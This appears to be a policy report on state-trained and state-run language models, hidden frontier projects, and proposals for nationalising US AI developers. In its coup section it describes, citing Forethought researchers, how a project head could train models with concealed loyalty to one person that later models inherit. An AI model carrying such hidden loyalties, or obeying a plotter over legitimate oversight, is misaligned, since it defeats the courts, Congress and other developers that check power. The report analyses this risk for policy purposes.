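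Britain could get some of the assurance France gets from a domestic developer without having one of its own. It could keep an open-weight model on military computers, test it regularly and switch to it if an American service stopped. This would cost far less than supporting a British rival to OpenAI, but Britain would still need staff who understood the model and could update it. Developers might also stop publishing their best weights, and the reserve model would then slowly become outdated.

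France cannot use Mistral's models to learn what an attacker could do with the next American one. It has set up its own counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, one of ten that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count outside Britain. Its testers would need access to unreleased American models too, in order to give French hospitals the same early warning as British ones.

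## Models that states build themselves

Britain and France leave the training of language models to companies. Switzerland, a much smaller country, has trained one with public money and published nearly everything about how it did so, which makes its model the best-documented one built by a state. Many other government "models" are websites through which officials use a company's model. The two kinds can have similar names. AuroraGPT, from an American laboratory, is a language model, while the US Air Force's NIPRGPT was a way to use models built by others.

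The table compares the best-known examples outside China. China's ChatBIT would belong next to the Israeli model.

| Model or tool | Who trained the model | Size and training data | Purpose | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public universities | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters; 15 trillion tokens of public text | General use, especially in many languages | Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 |
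| Unit 8200's model | Israeli military intelligence, perhaps starting from an existing model | Size unknown; reportedly 100 billion words of Arabic, partly intercepted | Answering questions about people under surveillance | In training in late 2024 |
| NIPRGPT (US Air Force) | Outside developers | Depends on the model behind it | Trying out chatbots on office work | Shut down in December 2025 |
| CamoGPT (US Army) | Outside developers | Depends on the model behind it | Office work, then testing AI agents | Running in January 2026 |
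| The CIA's tool | Unknown | Unknown | Analysing public information | Became public in 2023 |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | Unpublished | National security work | Pentagon planned to finish replacing it by October 2026 |

### Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in enough detail for others to repeat it. The team also published the weights, the code, snapshots of the model from earlier in training, and the scripts that assemble the data.

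The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies that others had made before the owners objected. It also used a training method that makes the model less likely to reproduce long passages of the training text.

Training the 70-billion-parameter version took an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a similar figure of 6.3 × 10^24. The team thinks it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, using about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

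Apertus is useful but far behind the best models. Federico Magnolfi, whose company adapts Apertus for clients, estimates in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. It also trailed open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Part of this gap exists because Apertus was trained without some of the data that other developers use. Version 1.5 reasons better and handles images and audio, and the team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

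Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement from CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's confidential files on individuals, without sending them to a commercial service. Apertus suits this work because it can handle the files privately and is strong at translation, and it has the further advantage that no foreign government can switch it off.

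### Unit 8200's Arabic model

In March 2025 the Guardian and its partners +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic-intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's account, under the title *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

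The evidence that the project existed is strong. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, three Israeli security sources confirmed it. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, also described it at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv, where he said his team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

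The figure of 100 billion words comes from one unnamed source, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had put the model into use. The New York Times later interviewed nine Israeli and American officials for an article on Israel's use of AI in the war. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises the article, which describes an Arabic model, which may well be the same one, for a chatbot that analyses messages and social media posts.

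After ChatGPT came out, Unit 8200 first asked OpenAI for direct access to the underlying model, to use on an offline system, but OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the dialects that people speak on the phone, and very little of that speech is on the internet. So even calls of no intelligence value, such as a man telling a friend that he is waiting outside the school, were useful for teaching the model how people talk.

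+972 Magazine does not specify whether the unit trained its model from scratch. A hundred billion words is perhaps one or two per cent of the text used to train Apertus. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch but plenty to teach an existing one a dialect, so unless the model is small, the unit seems more likely to have retrained an existing one.

The army wanted to ask the model about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the data came from people "not suspected of any crime" and could later help to establish suspicion. If the model wrongly reports that a man met a militant, he could end up in administrative detention, held without charge on undisclosed evidence for renewable six-month terms. He would have little chance of learning that a chatbot had made the connection. The army did not answer specific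 questions, but said that professionals oversee its use of technology to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

OpenAI's refusal did more to delay the army than to restrain it. Once Unit 8200 was training its own model, no company could set conditions on how the model was used. Anthropic had tried to set such conditions on the use of its models for surveillance of Americans. The army later bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

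+972 Magazine also mentions that British intelligence agencies are developing language models of their own, but gives no details.

### Government chatbots and special versions

The US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a platform for using language models, in June 2024 on the Pentagon's unclassified network, the NIPRNet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* describes it as "an experimental bridge" while officials explored commercial products. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, credits Collen Roller, a computer scientist at the laboratory, with creating it. Building such a platform takes much less work than training a language model.

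Five months after NIPRGPT launched, an official called it "a research experiment" and did not expect it to be the long-term tool, DefenseScoop reported. The Air Force closed it on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Users lost their chat histories, and DefenseScoop found that the Air Force had given them no tool for moving their work to the new system.

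The Army's CamoGPT lasted longer. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army was still using it to test AI agents in January 2026, although all Army staff could use GenAI.mil by then. According to CDAO (2026), the Pentagon also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, into GenAI.mil in June. The armed services seem to have used their in-house tools to learn what staff wanted from a chatbot, then turned to commercial ones.

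An agency that runs such an interface can decide who logs in, which documents the model can access and how long to keep the records, but it gets little practice in training models. The CIA's tool probably belongs in this category too, though it is hard to be sure without knowing which model it uses.

Anthropic does even the special training for Claude Gov. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer, Venado, on a classified network. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that researchers are using the machine to study how plutonium ages. The government owns the computer and can keep its secrets there, but it still depends on OpenAI for new models.

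### What the American energy laboratories are training

The Department of Energy is the most obvious candidate within the US government to train a large model openly. It has 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a department-led programme to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Trump's order, as quoted by the supercomputing writer Lockwood, calls for using federal data "to train scientific foundation models".

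So far, companies are doing much of the work on the general-purpose models. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in August that it would sponsor a family of open-weight models, starting with Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee, an American developer, obtains the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model. The laboratories contribute data that they have cleared for release, design research tasks and check the results. A task might involve an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and conflicting logs.

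The laboratories have reasons to want open weights. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that they may need to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a specialised field and run it on their own machines. Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, will supply the laboratories too, according to Axios's *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

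The laboratories are training some models themselves. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes specialised models that learn from simulations and experiments in fields such as chemistry and materials. Many of these may not be language models. The fact sheet also lists frontier reasoning models "tuned" for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal. These would be the closest to a frontier model retrained by the state, but the fact sheet does not identify the models or the data.

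Funding seems to limit the public part of the programme. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the awards funded a consortium to build "self-improving AI models". But the $320 million also had to cover a data platform and 14 robotics projects, and a single leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has trained language models from scratch, though not very large ones. Early coverage of its AuroraGPT project, such as TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with a trillion parameters. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes a later plan for models ranging from 8 billion to at least 400 billion parameters. The project's slides, *AuroraGPT: Training Foundation Models on Supercomputers*, show a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and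 a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training each took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, an eightieth of what Apertus took and less than a thousandth of 10^26.

*AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes an internally funded project at Argonne National Laboratory whose aims included learning how to train large language models. Argonne also ran a service that let its scientists choose from about 30 models, including its own AuroraGPT, Meta's Llama and Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

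Less is public about nuclear weapons work. The NNSA asked companies to submit ideas by January 2026 for developing AI in classified settings, preparing training data and building models. Scientific American reports that Genesis will use AI to search the results of old weapons tests and classified experiments. These sources show that the NNSA is interested in applying AI to secret data, but not that it has trained a large model on that data.

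### Could a state hide a frontier model?

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, on chips that can each perform 10^15 a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 7,900 chip-years

With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months.

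The Swiss experience suggests this is optimistic. Apertus was trained on chips of about this speed. Scaling up its team's estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips gives about 15,000 chip-years for 10^26 operations, or 60,000 chips for three months. The estimate leaves out trial runs and the chips needed to use the finished model. However, the newest chips are more than twice as fast, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations.

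A project with 30,000 chips would leave traces, but a government could disguise many of them.

- At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million. But Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and a cloud company could place the order without naming the agency behind it.
- The chips would draw about 17 megawatts if each used 560 watts, the figure that Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume, and cooling would add to that. The electricity supplier would notice, and satellites might spot a new building with large cooling units. However, many commercial data centres are bigger, and an agency might already have a suitable one.
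- Relatively few people have trained a frontier model, and many of them know one another. If forty of them stopped publishing and would not say where they worked, their former colleagues would talk. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

The training itself would be almost impossible to detect from outside, unlike a nuclear test, which seismometers can pick up from another continent. A smaller project would be even easier to hide. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 200 billion tokens, roughly the amount of text that Unit 8200 reportedly collected, takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. At the same 40% utilization, a hundred chips in an ordinary machine room could do this in 24 days.

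A state could also hold a frontier model without training one. If its spies stole the weights, it would need only enough chips to run them. Or a developer could give its own government an unannounced model, as some developers reportedly have for the NSA's reviews. Neither route needs a new data centre or a large team of researchers, so a secret copy of a company's model is more plausible than a secret model the state trained itself.

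### Chips or people

A rich country with access to chips would probably have more trouble finding people who know how to train a frontier model than paying for the hardware. The US intelligence agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year, so they could afford $900 million for hardware. The Department of Energy already has a lot of it. Argonne's Aurora supercomputer has roughly 10,000 nodes with six Intel graphics chips each, or about 60,000 chips. Yet the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT was trained on 64 nodes. Besides expertise, the constraints included other scientists' need for the machine and the work of adapting software to Intel's chips.

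Unit 8200's team made little progress until after October 2023, when reservists arrived from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A source told +972 Magazine that their knowledge had been "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Few other governments could call up such people for military service. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, because researchers who take the job can't publish their work or easily show it to a future employer.

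Some of this knowledge is about keeping thousands of chips working together. The Apertus team dealt with a driver fault that slowed training unpredictably and a Linux kernel flaw that crashed machines. In small trial runs, it also found a design that was 30 to 40% more efficient. A secret team could read about these solutions because the Swiss published them, but the leading developers keep many of their best methods to themselves.

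Better algorithms can greatly reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. If Nesov is right that recent methods have made training about three times as efficient, a government team without those methods would need about 90,000 chips to do what a leading developer could do with 30,000 in the same time. The team would also have to keep up with later improvements, or its secret model would soon be worse than those sold to the public.

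Hardware is a greater obstacle than talent for a state that faces export controls. China has many excellent researchers, but its developers struggle to get enough advanced chips. Most small countries lack both the researchers and the chips, but they can retrain an open-weight model with a modest team, as AI Singapore did when it adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages.

### What outsiders can find out

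There is no public evidence that any government has secretly trained a frontier model. How much this silence means depends on how likely such a project would be to come to light. Suppose an observer sees a 10% chance that a certain state has a secret project with 30,000 chips, and thinks that such a project would have leaked by now with a probability of one half. Having heard nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to about 5%:

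(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.05

The same observer might think there is an 80% chance that an intelligence agency has retrained an open-weight model on a hundred chips, and only a 5% chance that news of such a project would have leaked. Hearing of no leak would then lower the first estimate to 79%. These probabilities are invented, but the absence of a leak is stronger evidence against a large project than against a small one.

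Classification keeps most of the direct evidence from the public. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year, but not how much of it goes to training models. An agency can also classify a model's size, data, test results and even its existence.

Purchasing records sometimes reveal more. FedScoop found in federal spending records that the NNSA had awarded Amazon's cloud business $10 million for an "AWS Genesis Demonstrator", part of a $30 million contract that the agency expects to last until 2027. The NNSA's weapons office is paying for the project, which will test AI in a classified cloud. The records show the buyer, the supplier and the price, but not which models the NNSA will use or whether it will retrain them. US agencies do not have to list classified contracts in the public database, and if an agency's own staff train a model on computers it already has,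 there may be no new contract to list.

Anyone can request records from a US agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. It can also refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's AI agreements, and officials still blacked out important sections. Britain's freedom-of-information law does not cover its intelligence agencies, so nobody can use it to check whether they are developing language models.

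The leader of the project to build Unit 8200's model described it publicly in a lecture that few people noticed. Three sources later confirmed it to reporters.

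## Proposals for a government-run AI project

A government could also get frontier models by taking control of the companies that train them. The best-known prediction that the United States will do so is Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of a book-length essay that Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published in June of that year. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

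1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will be decisive in war. A lead of a few months could be enough, and the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
2. The companies developing it cannot protect it from Chinese spies.
3. China is still in the race and will make a formidable effort of its own.
4. The US government will therefore take charge of development, at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

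Aschenbrenner presents a government-run AI project mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. He does not want a company's chief executive to command what would be the world's most powerful weapon, and he thinks regulation would be too slow once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

Aschenbrenner expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which would not require literal nationalisation. It might be a joint venture that developers join more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, which goes further than he did.

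In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work. The government owned the factories and the bombs in the original Manhattan Project, but the Commission wanted this programme to work through private companies. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with them, and the Pentagon to give their supplies top priority. Congress has not set up such a programme. The nearest equivalent is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which leaves most training of general-purpose models to companies.

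### How the forecast has held up

Armed forces clearly value language models, but there is no public evidence that a model has decided a war or made any major weapon obsolete. Aschenbrenner's predictions about computer security were more accurate. He suggested that the first terrifying demonstration might be an AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", and expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April 2026. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. So far, Aschenbrenner's forecasts of model capabilities look more accurate than his forecasts of government action.

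His claim about security is harder to check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up a national project, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. Yet by the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights. Chinese developers have reportedly copied American models through distillation, which requires only ordinary accounts. Guards and vetted staff would not prevent that. To stop it, the government would have to close the models to the public and lose the customers who pay for them.

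A state project might not keep its secrets either. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Edward Snowden took classified documents from the NSA. The government knows more about foreign spies than companies do, so a state project would probably be more secure than today's arrangements, though not as secure as Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, correctly warned that China was not "at all out of the game yet". But it predicted that open-weight models would lag a couple of years behind the best, whereas Zhipu reportedly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a closed American project has much less to protect. A five-month lead could still be valuable if months decide wars, as *Situational Awareness* forecasts. The Trump administration does not seem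 to share that view, since it allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

No merged project had appeared by early December 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security promoted agreements with eight separate companies, and the Pentagon regrets having relied on only one for its classified work. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch of the September accord. Aschenbrenner also hoped for a close coalition of democracies, but that month the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had finished with them.

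The forecast has two years left to run. Part of it has arguably come true, because officials now influence who gets the most capable models. But it covers everything from defence contracts to government ownership, so almost any closer relationship between the government and developers could count as fulfilling it. A fairer test would be whether the leading developers' researchers have moved into one organisation under one chain of command, which has not happened.

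Private funding is one reason the US government may never take control of AI development. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. That share would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data centre programme. In 1942 only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb, but AI developers have other investors, so Washington cannot gain control simply by offering to pay.

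### A bomb or a power station

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts his premises about the technology but rejects his conclusion. Electricity, steel and computing are all essential to modern armies, yet governments mostly buy them from private suppliers. A bomber depends on electricity, but an enemy with electricity still cannot build the bomber without its blueprints. Armies therefore keep only the last few steps of production secret, though nuclear weapons are an exception.

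On this view, a language model is more like electricity than a bomb. It becomes militarily useful when somebody connects it to secret data and other software, both of which governments already know how to protect. The Pentagon's Maven system works in much this way.

One reader replied that AI, unlike electricity, depends on training a model on an enormous cluster of chips, which is very hard to reproduce. Anyone who steals the model's weights can skip that training, so the government has a strong reason to help guard them.

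Both arguments have some merit, depending on the task. A model that plans air strikes is of little use without intelligence about targets, but Mythos Preview found serious flaws in widely used software without secret data. For hacking, the model itself is already close to being the weapon. That is a good reason to guard its weights and choose its first users carefully, but it does not mean the state has to own the developer.

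### Would rivals sabotage it?

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

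If the United States moved its best researchers to a desert site next to a vast new data centre, Chinese officials could see the building from space and conclude that within a year they may be unable to defend themselves. They might start by using malware to covertly disrupt the project's AI training. If that failed, they could attack the cooling or the power supply, with a missile strike as the last resort. American officials would have the same options against a Chinese project.

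The risk of attack by rivals is an argument against anyone trying for an AI monopoly, since a private company with a large enough lead would face it too. But a state project is more provocative, because rivals would take it as a sign that the government intends to use the result. It also puts the staff and machines in one place, which makes them easier to guard but also easier to attack.

The deterrent has weaknesses of its own. Rivals would have to know how close a hidden training run is to success and destroy every copy of the weights. A missile strike on American soil could start a nuclear war, so the threat of one is not very believable. Covert sabotage is more plausible, though it would probably only delay a project.

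### Who could stage a coup?

Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He notes that the executive might not need the company's employees, since AI would have automated most of their work. He trusts the state more because its courts, elections and laws have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

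Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, think a single project would make a coup easier. In the past, plotters needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them could refuse to stop the coup from succeeding. If AI systems do those jobs, plotters need only the systems' obedience. The head of a project might train models to obey one person, or hide that loyalty so that later models inherit it. With several independent developers, a plotter would have to corrupt more than one of them, and each could use its own models to check the others' for tampering.

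Aschenbrenner's case for a government-run project depends partly on generals refusing illegal orders. But if AI can replace a company's employees, it can presumably replace many soldiers and civil servants too. That check would therefore weaken at about the time the project gave the government its new weapon. Courts and Congress could still intervene, but only if they found out about a plot in time.

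With several private developers, more chief executives could abuse their power, and Congress can watch one project more easily than five. Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm the project's main officials, and points out that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has centralised development and proposes seven features to make the project less dangerous. This is sensible planning, but the people in charge would gain the most from weakening those features. Keeping several developers, all under public rules, seems safer as long as none of them is far ahead.

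### New calls for public ownership

Few of the 2026 proposals rely on Aschenbrenner's argument about spies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives should not depend on oligarchs. It begins with a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman treats this as permission to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal. He has a stronger case when he argues more broadly that a company should not draft the rules for its own weapons.

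Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in The Guardian that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies prove unviable in the market, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. A new model may earn good money for only a few months before a better one appears, and cheap Chinese models limit what developers can charge. Schneier and Sanders believe the companies' work would be valuable to society even if the business failed.

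If the government rescued a failing AI company, it would avoid having to seize a healthy one, and the price would be low. But it would also take on the company's losses and have to keep paying for new models, because the ones it had bought would soon be out of date.

Opponents include Adam Thierer, who argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution brings the same demand for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. This is a fair warning, but such demands were not always wrong, since few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

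### Steps short of ownership

Governments can gain some control over developers without running them. The table compares four ways of doing so with a single state project.

| Step | Who controls use | Who controls release | Who controls security | What still checks the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | The company | The company | The company | Other shareholders and company law |
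| Order under the Defense Production Act | The state, for its own orders | The company | The company | Courts, and Congress when it renews the act |
| Security clearances | The state, for secret work | The company, for public models | The state decides who sees secrets | Little, since courts rarely overturn a refusal |
| Officials inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act draft | The company, within federal standards | The commerce secretary can block it | The company, with officials watching | Due process and the limits Congress sets |
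| Single state project | The state | The state | The state | Congress and the courts, if they know enough |

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government ownership stakes after calling Democrats socialists.

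A minority stake would give the public a share of the profits but little say over the models, unless the shares carried special voting rights. State ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If it owned a tenth of a company worth $500 billion, and blocking a dangerous model cut the company's value by 5%, the public's stake would fall by $2.5 billion. Officials might also be tempted to go easier on that company than on its competitors.

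The Defense Production Act is most useful when the state wants something a company already sells. In a crisis, the Pentagon could tell a cloud company to run military work before anyone else's. It is much less clear that the act would let officials order a developer to train a new model without its usual restrictions, as Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic do. A developer could argue that it had no such product to supply. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the act as a possible way to force companies into a central project, but that would require an even broader reading of the act.

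**Security clearances** give the state power over individual employees. An official can remove a troublesome engineer from secret work by revoking a clearance, without giving the company any order. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting for researchers, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. This would make spying harder, but it would also exclude many of the foreign researchers American developers rely on.

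Clearances also depend on honest disclosure. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had not reported a relationship with a businesswoman whose company is at the centre of an inquiry into chips diverted to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this seems to violate his clearance. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

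### Officials inside the companies

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. A model can be dangerous before its release, as were those that found the weaknesses in encryption.

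Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. It would first need a reliable measure of capabilities, and training compute has turned out to be a poor one.

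Two competing bills would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. Government evaluators would depend less on the companies they test and could more easily use classified information, but they might pass what they learned to agencies that wanted to exploit it. The draft therefore needs rules about who sees the results, like the confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409.

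The current arrangement lets AI companies choose their own auditors, and an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason not to be too critical. Under the September accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but face no penalty if they miss the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

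The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, and its sponsors promise due process for developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stricter rules. If the final text guarantees due process, a developer would have more protection than Anthropic had when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

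Developers may want a law that limits the government's discretion. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's own draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is a serious flaw in a safety bill, though it is easy to see why the company would want such limits after June.

The SAFE AI Act's timing may be its biggest problem. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but the standards and evaluators that should inform that decision would not be in place for 18 months, when most of the act would take effect. Developers could go through several generations of models in that time.

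Maloy is the bill's only Republican sponsor. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be running the project itself by then.
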